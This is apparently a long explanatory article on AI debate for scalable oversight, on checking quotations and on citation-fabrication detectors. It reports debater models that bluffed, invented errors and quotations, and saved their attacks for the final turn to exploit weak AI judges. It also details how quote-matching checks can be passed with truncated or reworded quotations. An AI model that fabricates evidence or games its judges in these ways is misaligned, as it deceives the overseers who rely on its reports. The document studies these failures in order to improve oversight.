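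Such quotations should be the easiest kind of fabrication to catch. The judge could see both the problem and the solution, and a simple program could have searched them for the quoted words. If a judge misses an invented quotation from a text in front of it, it is even less likely to catch one from a paper it can't open. Labelling a quotation as unverified may not be enough, since judges in other debate experiments have believed quotations labelled that way.

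Giving the solver a rebuttal turn partly made up for the weaker judge. The weakened judge's verdicts stayed reliable for longer, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal showed no benefit in early tests. In one debate, the solver had correctly found x and y from the equations y = ¾x and xʸ = yˣ. The critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative but named no error. The solver explained why the step was correct, and the judge accepted the solution. The solver also learned to write in capitals and accuse the critic in some rebuttals.

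The critic's inability to tell right solutions from wrong ones probably doesn't fully explain its bluffing. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge rarely changed its initial view. Training may therefore still reward a critic more for bluffing, even when it can tell which solutions are right.

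In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the debaters to mislead the judge. The solver at first gave wrong answers on purpose but soon learned to ignore the instruction, because right answers won more often. The critic, facing the weakened judge, kept making up errors throughout training.

Wells and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in a concurrent experiment that also used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. It condemned both correct and incorrect solutions in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In longer debates, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and attack it only in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer.

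Kenton and colleagues note that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve before training. They believe this led Wells and colleagues to handicap the model by limiting the length of its reasoning. The DeepMind problems left both the solver and the critic more room to improve, which may be why debate kept the judge more reliable there.

But the DeepMind critic also exploited the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. A limit of 50 to 150 words, depending on the run, prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a real error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to learn to exploit current judges unless the rules restrict them.

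### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post that accompanies the paper of the same title, argue that it mostly doesn't matter if the critic lies. After training, developers keep only the solver's first answer. The critic's job is to attack that answer as hard as it can, whether or not the answer is right. If this leads the solver to give right answers, the method has worked, even if the critic lied. The results partly support this argument. With the weakened judge, the solver's accuracy improved about as much when the critic had instructions to mislead as when it didn't.

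The argument is less convincing for debates about outside evidence. A solver in mathematics can protect itself against false objections by showing its steps, since even a weak judge can follow some of them. In the nurse debate, the critic might invent a passage retracting the conclusion of a real sleep study. The debater that cited the study could only deny that the passage exists, and if the judge can't open the paper, both debaters might learn to fabricate. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that plausible but false arguments may be harder to detect outside mathematics.

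Lies could also affect the solver more directly. The solver and the critic are the same model, so training that rewards the critic for bluffing also changes the model that developers will later use to answer questions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that a model rewarded for circumventing its user's intentions could become more willing to do so in other tasks. Their warning is about coding agents, but the same concern applies to a critic rewarded for inventing quotations. The experiments measured only whether the solver's final answers were right, so they can't rule out this effect. If people plan to read the debate itself before making a decision, as hospital staff might, the critic's lies matter even if the solver is honest.

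Debate training therefore made the judge more reliable overall but rewarded bluffing wherever the judge couldn't check. A stronger judge and a rebuttal turn both helped. Penalties for proven fabrication might help too, because in these experiments a critic that invented a quotation risked only the judge's disbelief.

### A ban on unproved references

Kenton and colleagues also told the judge how to treat outside sources that the solver cited. The solver could use standard definitions and well-known facts from an undergraduate mathematics degree. If a solution relied on a more advanced theorem, a paper or a blog post, the judge had to count the solution as incorrect unless it included a complete proof of the cited result. The researchers also warned the judge that the solver might cite results that don't exist.

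Under this rule, the judge only has to notice the reference and check the proof, without looking up a source. An invented theorem doesn't help the solver, because the solver can't prove it unless it happens to be true.

The rule also has drawbacks. A solver that reaches the right answer with a real advanced theorem can lose for leaving out a proof published long ago. Including the proof makes the solution longer and gives a weak judge more to misunderstand. Judges also have to decide which results count as standard, and they may disagree. The rule applies only to the solver, so the critic could still invent quotations. Kenton and colleagues report no runs without the rule, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed to their results.

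In mathematics, a proof can replace most citations, but claims about the world, such as the one about nurses' errors, can't be proved that way. A ban on unproved references would exclude the invented sleep study but also every real one, leaving the judge to decide from general reasoning about tiredness. A more practical rule for such questions would admit a reference only if the judge or a program can open the source and compare it with the claim.

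## How have debate experiments checked quotations and sources?

Several debate experiments have checked quotations in an easy setting, where debaters quote from a single text and a program searches a copy of it for the quoted words. This method, called quote matching, easily catches invented quotations, but it doesn't check whether a real quotation supports the claim beside it. Judges in these experiments still reached wrong verdicts, often because the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong lines. Debate has also helped people judge claims about COVID-19 when the debaters had outside sources, but that result is weak evidence about whether their citations were sound.

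### Searching for the quoted words

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, gave AI debaters the same kind of task that Michael and colleagues had given to people. The science fiction stories were typically about 7,000 tokens long, and again only the debaters could read them. Over three rounds, one argued for the correct answer to a question and the other for the most tempting wrong answer, in at most 150 words per turn. The check on quotations worked as follows:

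1. The debater puts each quotation between markers that identify it as a quote.
2. A program converts both the quotation and the story to lower case and strips out the punctuation.
3. The program searches the story for the quotation as one unbroken string.
4. If it finds the string, it labels the quotation as verified. If not, it labels it as unverified.
5. The judge reads the argument with these labels, and so does the opponent before its next turn.

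If a debater leaves out the markers, the program doesn't check the words, and the judge's instructions say to treat them as unverified. Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

The search doesn't use a language model, so it takes very little compute and debaters can't change the result by arguing. It ignores capitals and punctuation, which prevents some trivial failures, such as when a debater begins a sentence with words from the middle of one in the source. The "verified" label is useful only because the program applies it, since debaters who could label their own quotations would soon label all of them.

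The debaters' instructions said that a fact checker would look for each quotation in the story and that unverified ones would count against them. In the strongest version, a debater wrote 16 arguments, the program labelled the quotations in each, and another model picked the most persuasive argument to show the judge. Like the judge, that model couldn't see the story, and it was told to distrust unverified quotations, so it was less likely to pick an argument with an invented quotation.

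Judges can favour confident writing, so a protocol might have another model rewrite both sides' arguments in the same neutral style. The program would then have to check the original arguments, because a rewrite could make an accurate quotation fail by changing "fell slightly" to "declined", or let a debater escape the penalty by accidentally correcting a misquotation. The rewriting model would also need to leave every quotation and its label unchanged, which a second search could confirm. Models do make mistakes with quotations. In some of the debates that Khan and colleagues ran, a critic model with access to the story suggested better quotations, and the researchers list misquotation by the critic as a problem still to fix.

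### A true quotation that fails and a misleading one that passes

Suppose the sleep study in the nurse debate contains these two sentences: "Nurses on the longer schedule, introduced in March, made fewer errors. These results do not justify a guaranteed rest period." The table shows how the program would label four quotations from the study.

| Quotation | Label | Is the quotation fair? |
|---|---|---|
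| "made fewer errors" | Verified | Yes |
| "made far fewer errors" | Unverified | No, the debater added "far" |
| "Nurses on the longer schedule ... made fewer errors" | Unverified | Yes, the dots replace a harmless detail |
| "justify a guaranteed rest period" | Verified | No, the debater cut off "do not" |

The program gets the first two right. In the third, it removes the dots and searches for "nurses on the longer schedule made fewer errors". The study doesn't contain those words as an unbroken string, so the quotation fails. In the fourth, the debater writes that the results "justify a guaranteed rest period". That exact phrase appears in the study, so the quotation passes even though the study concludes the opposite.

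Removing punctuation also lets a debater change the meaning of a quotation. If a character in a story asks, "You trust the pilot?", the debater can present the words as a statement and the program will still find them.

The software that Khan and colleagues used could also cut quotations short automatically. When too few of a debater's arguments were within the word limit, it shortened some that were too long. If the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation there so that it could still check the remaining words. A line such as "The captain was innocent of theft but guilty of murder" might then end after "theft" and pass the check. The software added a note that it had shortened the argument, which gave an attentive judge some warning.

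The problem with ellipses came up in a real debate in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024). This Google DeepMind study came before the one on mathematics problems and used much the same check. One debater had to argue that the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. It quoted the article as "The common bile duct... is formed by the union of" two other ducts, one of which is the cystic duct. The program labelled the quotation as unverified because the dots replaced part of the text.

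The quotation was fair. The debater wrongly inferred that because one duct helps to form another, the two are the same duct, and no search for words could catch that mistake. The false alarm counted against a debater who happened to be wrong, but an honest debater who shortened a long sentence would have received the same label.

A designer could loosen the search to avoid such false positives, but this creates new ways to cheat. If the program allows dots in a quotation and checks only that the parts appear in the right order, "These results ... justify a guaranteed rest period" would pass, even though the dots replace "do not". If the program accepts near matches, it might pass "These results do justify a guaranteed rest period", which has eight of the nine words in the original sentence. An exact search would reject that quotation because the "not" is missing from the middle, but it would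 still miss a "not" that comes just before or after the quoted words.

A simpler remedy is to keep the exact search and show the judge the whole sentence containing the matched words, perhaps with the sentence before it. The judge would then see the missing "do not". But the judge would also have more to read, and a debater could still quote a complete sentence out of context.

### How accurate were the judges?

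Khan and colleagues ran their experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, mainly with GPT-4-Turbo. Models have improved greatly since then, so the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest. The human results come from 21 judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
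| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate and consultancy used the same quotation check, so debate's advantage came from the presence of an opponent, not from the check alone. Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time. An AI judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate with checked quotations recovered much, but not all, of the accuracy lost when the judge couldn't read it.

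Human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters between rounds. Their questions could only draw out what the debaters were willing to say, and the judges still couldn't check the story themselves.

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The better debaters also used more verified quotations. As a rough measure of invented quotations, the researchers counted those of more than seven words that shared no word sequence with the story. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer of these than the weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo.

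Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story that fits that answer, and the judge would have no way to find out. The finding that persuasive debaters help the judge therefore may not hold in debates where nobody checks the sources.

### Quotations without arguments

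To find out what the quotations contributed, the researchers compared three versions of each protocol, in which the models could present only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. In both debate and consultancy, it was least accurate with arguments alone, because models arguing for the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was most accurate with quotations alone, since any free text gave the side with the wrong answer more room to persuade.

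This result is awkward for debate, because the arguments are supposed to help the judge find the truth. Kenton and colleagues think it suggests that the quotation check contributed more to accuracy than the arguments did. They also doubt that people supervising AI systems far more capable than themselves would realistically have such a tool. Their doubt seems most justified when the systems know or can work out things that no text states. When the dispute is about what a document contains, as in much of the nurse debate, it is reasonable to ask for a searchable text.

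Bare quotations may also be more useful for these stories than for other sources. Every question had a clear answer that careful readers could find in the text, so the debater with the right answer usually had better lines to quote. A judge might struggle to interpret a quotation from a sleep study without an explanation of how the researchers counted errors. Khan and colleagues kept both quotations and arguments in their main experiments because people find this format more natural to read.

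Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly based their decisions on the quotations.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the check, because the version with only arguments had no quotations. To measure the value of the labels, a researcher has to keep the quotations the same and change only what the judge learns about them.

### Judges that ignored the labels

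Khan and colleagues ran a test of this kind while developing instructions for the AI judge. Using debates on 150 questions, they removed the labels from some transcripts and changed "verified" to "unverified" for one of the two debaters in others. They left the rest of the text unchanged.

With the first set of instructions, the judge's accuracy stayed about the same whatever they did. The program worked as intended, but the judge gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones when reaching its verdict.

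The researchers then explained the labels more explicitly and told the judge to consider, before deciding, whether it could trust each side's quotations. Accuracy now depended on the labels, as hoped. It was high when the debater with the wrong answer had the unverified quotations, and low when the debater with the right answer had them. They report that judges still sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations, against their instructions.

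Yin and colleagues found that warning judges about fake citations also improved verdicts, but their judges had no labels showing which references were good. A judge with reliable labels can dismiss invented quotations and keep real ones.

But a checker's mistakes do more harm when the judge is strict. When the altered labels affected the debater with the right answer, they were in effect false positives, and they led the judge to the wrong verdict. An honest debater that uses an ellipsis could lose in the same way. None of the human judges' wrong verdicts after debates involved unverified quotations from the side with the right answer, which suggests that GPT-4-Turbo could usually copy from a story accurately. Copying exactly was easy because the debater and the program had the same clean text.

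Quotations from published papers would be harder to check. The debater may have read a preprint while the program searches the final version, or a page break may have left a footnote in the middle of a sentence. A translated quotation would fail even if the translation were faithful. For such sources, "not found in this copy" would be a more accurate label than "unverified", and the judge would need to know that the search can fail even when the quotation is genuine.

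### Why checked quotations still misled judges

The researchers read all 161 debates and consultancies in which a human judge reached the wrong verdict, and recorded what had gone wrong. These made up 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the percentages for the causes add up to more than 100.

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts after debate | Share of wrong verdicts after consultancy |
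|---|---|---|
| The side with the right answer chose poor quotations | 67% | 13% |
| Quotations could hardly show the right answer | 26% | 5% |
| The side with the right answer didn't respond well to its opponent | 26% | Does not apply |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The right answer required large inferences from the story | 14% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer | Does not apply | 74% |
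| The judge believed a consultant with the wrong answer despite no plausible evidence | Does not apply | 14% |

In two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater with the right answer had quoted badly. Often that debater didn't use a line in the story that proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim. Debaters also wasted space by repeating quotations from earlier rounds. Quote matching can't help with these failures, because it checks only what a debater quotes. Invented quotations had largely stopped being the problem, and the main limit had become the debater's skill at finding evidence.

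One of these debates was about what a character called Paul was doing in Tangier. In the story, Paul and the narrator are both visitors from space. Paul is looking for meat, and the narrator is looking for places to bring tourists who enjoy watching wars. The debater with the wrong answer quoted the narrator's words about tourists and claimed Paul had said them. The other debater objected that the narrator was the speaker, but kept repeating the same quotation about meat.

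The judge noticed that neither debater had quoted anything to show who was speaking. The judge sided with the wrong debater with 55% confidence, partly because the program had highlighted that debater's quotation. The highlighting meant only that the words were in the story, but the judge also took it as a reason to trust the debater about who said them. The debater with the right answer could have prevented this by quoting the narrator's question just before the line about meat. The narrator asks what the other visitor is doing on Earth, which shows who is answering.

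In another debate, the opponent did expose a misplaced quotation. The question was about a hike taken by two friends, Eddie and Teena. One debater claimed that Eddie taught Teena about isotopes on the hike, and quoted his explanation. The other replied that Eddie gave the explanation later, at dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking him for it. The judge chose the right answer with 85% confidence. This worked because the second debater also had the story and knew where to look.

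A consultant has no opponent to point out what it omits. One consultant argued that a man called Haron Gorka was using a false name, and accurately quoted townspeople who had never heard of him. In the story, Gorka is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant left out a line about centuries of travel between stars. The judge asked two sensible questions, got more quotations about the townspeople, and chose the wrong answer with 55% confidence. The consultant cited the story selectively, but every quotation it used could have passed the check.

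Sometimes the judge can see from the quotation itself that it doesn't support the claim. Another consultant argued that a senator had reprimanded a man called Conners, citing a passage in which Conners scolds a colleague for getting a senator's secretary drunk. When the judge asked for a passage that showed the reprimand, the consultant admitted that it was only an inference. The judge rejected the answer with 85% confidence. The check had established what the passage contained, and the judge read it to decide whether it supported the claim. The judge could do this because the passage was short and in plain English. With a technical passage, a judge might need a model to help with the comparison, and the model can make mistakes.

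Khan and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how common each problem was. In these examples, a label such as "verified" implies more than the program has established. "These words appear in the story" would be clearer, and might have kept the judge in the Tangier debate from trusting the attribution.

### Other experiments with checked quotations

The earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues gave the judge slightly more context. Next to the debate, the screen listed all the quotations so far in the order they appeared in the story. That would have helped in the debate about the hike, where the dispute was over when Eddie spoke, but less in the Tangier debate, where two characters speak one after the other.

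Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. By the end of an average debate between people, the judge had seen only 3.5% of the story. In consultancies the figure was 5.8%, yet judges were wrong more often, so the extra evidence evidently didn't make up for the lack of an opponent. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can trust a claim without a quotation if a well-informed opponent had the chance to refute it and didn't. In consultancy, the judge has little reason to believe anything except the quotations.

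The same experiment shows that checking quotations achieves little when debaters quote badly. GPT-4 debaters used about 127 of the 500 characters available for new quotations in each round, compared with 362 for human debaters. Repetition made up 35% of what GPT-4 debaters quoted, compared with 3% for people. Human judges were less accurate with these GPT-4 debaters than with the GPT-4-Turbo debaters that Khan and colleagues later used. Khan and colleagues had a newer model, wrote the instructions more carefully and selected from 16 arguments, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

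Kenton and colleagues extended quote matching beyond questions about stories to yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles and very difficult science questions. For the science questions, both debaters had to quote from an expert's explanation of the correct answer, even the one defending the wrong answer. The researchers also renamed the marker from "quote" to "passage". When it was "quote", models tended to extract lines of dialogue, and they often extracted nothing from articles without characters.

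On these tasks, most judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy or no help. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article itself, even judges weaker than the two models debating extracts from it. Debate with checked quotations is therefore mainly useful when the judge can't read the source, for example because it is too long or too technical. If a judge can open a source, even for only one or two disputed citations, the results suggest that it should.

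The study also included tasks with no article, so a program had no text to search. In a sample of 12 wrong verdicts on TruthfulQA, the researchers found one debate that no judge could have decided without verified outside information. That is a small share of a small sample, and the judge may already have known a lot about those questions. The problem would probably be more common in debates about recent or specialised research.

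### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Real disputes can seldom be settled by consulting one text that everyone accepts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. Experts had already judged each claim true or false based on scientific papers. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, which received reference sources and were supposed to cite them properly.

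Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptical of those views. They decided whether a claim was true before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, during which they could ask questions. Each protocol had 448 sessions.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
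| Mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy and raised that of the sceptical judges. For the sceptical judges, the difference between debate and consultancy was small enough to be due to chance.

The consultancy results show that giving an adviser sources helps little if nobody opposes it. The consultants had reference sources too. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge still had the right answer at the end in only 49.3% of these sessions, and the figure was 39.5% among mainstream judges.

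Debate offered some protection against this. Mainstream judges went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. An opponent with sources of its own seems to make it harder to mislead a judge who starts out right.

The experiment can't show that the debaters checked each other's citations. Both protocols gave the models sources, so the comparison measures the effect of adding an opponent, not the effect of the citations or of any check on them. The opponent may have raised accuracy by exposing a citation that didn't support its claim, by presenting a better study, or simply by reminding the judge that there was another side.

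When experiments measure accuracy, a debate also counts as a success whenever the verdict is right, even if the winner misquoted a source. A debater with sound citations could still lose because the judge didn't believe them. To learn how well debate detects bad citations, researchers would need to compare each citation with its source and record whether the opponent objected and whether the judge took the objection into account.

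Another difference is that judges of the stories had almost no way to know what happened apart from the quotations, so a checked quotation could settle the matter. Judges of the COVID-19 claims had years of experience and firm opinions, and could reach the right verdict while ignoring every citation. For these reasons, the 7-point gain is good evidence that an opponent helps people judge contested claims, but weak evidence that debaters can be left to check each other's sources.

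## How can a system check that a cited source exists?

Quote matching works when a program already has the text. If a debater cites a paper or web page from outside the debate, the program first has to check whether the source exists, usually by looking it up in databases of publications. This check takes seconds and can catch most invented references. But databases are incomplete, so it also flags some real sources, and a debater can exploit its weaknesses to pass.

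### The lookup, step by step

The simplest checker is a language model that judges from memory whether a reference is real. Neralla and colleagues recommend retrieving the details from an index of actual publications instead. Most lookups of this kind work roughly as follows:

1. The program extracts the reference from the text and splits it into fields, such as the title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, identifier and link.
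2. If the reference has an identifier, the program resolves it. The most common kind, a DOI, is a permanent code that a publisher registers for a paper, and the registry can tell the program which paper has that code.
3. If the identifier is missing or doesn't settle the matter, the program searches several bibliographic databases for the title.
4. The program scores how similar the cited title is to each title it finds, and compares the authors, venue and year with those of the best match.
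5. It returns "found" if the details agree, "mismatched" if a similar record exists but some details differ, and "not found" if no record comes close.

Much depends on how similar the titles have to be. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, counts a similarity of at least 85% as a match and anything from 50% to 85% as a partial match. One common way to calculate similarity is to count the single-character edits that turn one title into the other:

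similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer title)

Suppose the sleep study in the nurse debate is called "Longer rest between shifts and errors among hospital nurses". If a debater changes "Longer" to "Shorter", the altered title differs by four edits in 60 characters, so it is 93% similar and passes. If the database also lists a subtitle, "a randomised trial in twelve hospitals", an honest debater that leaves it out scores only 60%. İlter added two rules to prevent such mistakes. Every long word in the cited title must have a close counterpart in the record, and the program also compares titles without their subtitles.

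The order of the searches affects how many a checker has to run. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes a checker called CiteTracer that first looks in a store of references it has already confirmed. It then follows any link in the citation, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web, stopping as soon as the evidence shows that the citation is real. Most real citations therefore need only one or two stages, while a fabricated one goes through all of them.

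### Why "not found" doesn't mean "fabricated"

In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no real publication. A reader's question prompted İlter to check the result, and İlter withdrew it in November. The new audit found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

Most of the original 17% were software errors. The software had read the references from PDF files, where missing spaces often joined an identifier to the words after it. The combined string didn't resolve, so the software labelled the identifier as invented. Of the 939 references it flagged, 652 were real papers that the new program confirmed automatically. Another 208 matched nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably scraps of tables and captions. None of the 13 fabrications was among the 939, and nine of them were in 16 papers from which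 the old software had failed to extract any citations.

Even with clean data, 138 references still had no match after a second round of searches, so İlter went through them with help from an AI assistant. Only seven were fabricated, which means that treating every unmatched reference as fake would have been wrong about 95% of the time. Of the others, 57 were sources that scholarly databases often leave out, such as blog posts, technical reports and theses, and 56 were real papers that the searches had missed. Most of the rest were real works whose entries were damaged.

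It would also have missed almost half of the fabrications. In the first round of automatic checks, eight of the 13 counted as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real papers.

A lookup can also fail because a database is offline or refuses automated requests. İlter records these cases as "not checked". CiteTracer labels a citation "potential" when the evidence is inconclusive, for example when an author appears as "Kate" in one place and "Katherine" in another. As with quotations, the label in a debate should report only what the program did, for example "not found in these four databases".

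### Counting fabrications in 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found a way to estimate how many references are fabricated without identifying which ones. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), where researchers post work before peer review, and in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

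Their program searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers inspected many of the remaining 4.9% and found that most failures came from non-academic sources or badly extracted titles. They had a language model remove references that didn't look academic, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search cut it to 1.54%. Finally, they looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar, which covers more sources than most databases.

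Some references remained unmatched even then, but this had also been true before chatbots existed. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the old rate as the error rate of their method and the excess over it as fabrication. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

estimated fabrications = N × (u − b)

The number of fabricated references in a period can be estimated as N(u − b), where N is the number of references, u is the share unmatched, and b is the share unmatched before language models came into wide use. If b were 0.5% and u were 0.9%, a million references would include about 4,000 fabrications. The researchers used a regression to compare u with b.

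By August 2025, an estimated 0.21% of references on bioRxiv were fabricated, compared with 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities. The estimate for all of 2025 was 146,932 fabricated references, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. Most of the affected papers contained only a few fabricated references among many real ones.

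Zhao and colleagues consider this a conservative estimate because they checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as real. But the method assumes that nothing else changed. If authors began to cite more reports and web pages that databases don't cover, some of the excess would be real sources, although the cleaning step should have removed many of them.

A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) summarises an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated citations among about 97 million in biomedical papers, or roughly 0.004%. The audit covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed identifier. It counted a reference as fabricated only if the reference didn't match the identifier's record and its title appeared in no major database.

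Human checks stop few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared the papers that arXiv accepted with 30,981 that its moderators rejected. Fabricated references were about 4.5 times as common in the rejected papers, but an estimated 78.8% of all fabricated references still passed moderation. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also looked at the journal versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the non-existent citations were still there. Editors and expert reviewers often miss these citations, so a debate judge is also unlikely to notice one without looking it up.

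The excess method doesn't identify which references are fabricated, so it can't directly help that judge, who has to rule on one particular citation.

### How accurate are the checkers?

Researchers test checkers on references known to be real or fabricated. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *HALLMARK*, a test set of 2,526 references with 14 types of error. The easiest types to check include DOIs that don't exist and publication dates in the future. Harder ones include real authors with an invented title and real DOIs that belong to a different paper. The hardest include titles that differ from a real one by a word or two. The table shows results on the main development set.

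| Checker | Fabrications caught | Real references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
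| bibtex-updater (fixed lookup rules) | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for unclear cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Access to databases helped GPT-5.1 catch more fabrications but also made it produce more false positives. The effect was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In tests from May, its false positive rate was 12.7% from memory and 43.1% with access to a lookup tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, although each database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only when several databases have no record of it or when a record contradicts it.

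The last row of the table shows the benefit of having the lookup program settle the clear cases and the language model investigate only the unclear ones. But Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the test set, so they treat its results as an upper bound.

Swapped authors and slightly altered titles were the hardest errors for almost every model to detect. Many models also wrongly flagged real papers published after their training data ended. GPT-5.1's false positive rate rose from 41.1% to 75.9% on papers from 2024 and 2025. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved a model's rate by 10 to 37 points. Newer models may do better, but any checker that relies on memory will have trouble with papers it has never seen.

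Shi and colleagues tested checkers on two sets of references. One set includes fabricated references they made by altering real ones, and the other includes fabricated references they collected from real manuscripts. Their checker, CiteAudit, searches the web and then scholarly sources, after which another model compares the details.

| Checker | Altered references: caught | Altered references: false positives | Real manuscripts: caught | Real manuscripts: false positives |
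|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the first set and almost half of the 2,889 in the second, so the false positive rates don't support Shi and colleagues' description of the two sets of results as consistent. A checker that flags few real references in a test with artificial errors may therefore wrongly flag many honest debaters' citations when the references are as untidy as those in real papers. The researchers also found that chatbots instructed to search didn't reliably do so, which may explain part of the inconsistency. CiteAudit took about 11 seconds to check ten references, so speed is not the main obstacle.

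CiteTracer did similarly well in its developers' tests. When the references were already in a structured format, it caught 1,154 of 1,156 fabrications. It labelled 34 of 1,023 real references as fabricated (3.3%) and another 24 as "potential". When it extracted the references from PDFs, it wrongly labelled 6.8% of the real ones as fabricated. It also flagged 796 of 807 references from papers that a conference had rejected for fabrication, and labelled the other 11 as "potential". This last test is less informative because it contained no real references and the conference's own automated system had already caught the fabrications.

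Badalova and Mayr tested five publicly available tools, all built by others, on 104 references from three documents. They checked each reference by hand and found that 71 were sound and 33 had problems, ranging from unverifiable sources to wrong DOIs.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
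| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Even the most cautious tool wrongly flagged 28% of the sound references. The test is small, and errors in extracting references from PDFs explain some of the false positives. Still, these rates are far above the 3% to 5% that developers report for their best systems.

The same tool can also perform very differently across tests. Hallucinator caught 88% of the problem references in this test but only 26.5% of the fabrications in the PDF test by Li and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions, and the errors in their test sets differed. A designer choosing a checker for debates would need to test it on citations that debaters have written.

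The rankings also depend on whether wrong details count as fabrication. Four of the 14 error types in HALLMARK involve real papers cited with wrong details. If flagging those citations counts as a false accusation, bibtex-updater ranks higher alone than when combined with a language model.

### How often is a flag right?

Most flags can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a checker catches 95% of fabricated citations and wrongly flags 3% of real ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 citations.

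| | 2% are fabricated | 30% are fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citations | 20 | 300 |
| Fabricated citations flagged | 19 | 285 |
| Real citations | 980 | 700 |
| Real citations flagged | about 29 | 21 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 40% | about 93% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. When fabrication is rare, there are so many real citations that 3% of them outnumber the fabricated ones. With p for the share of citations that are fabricated, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the share of flags that are right is:

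p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

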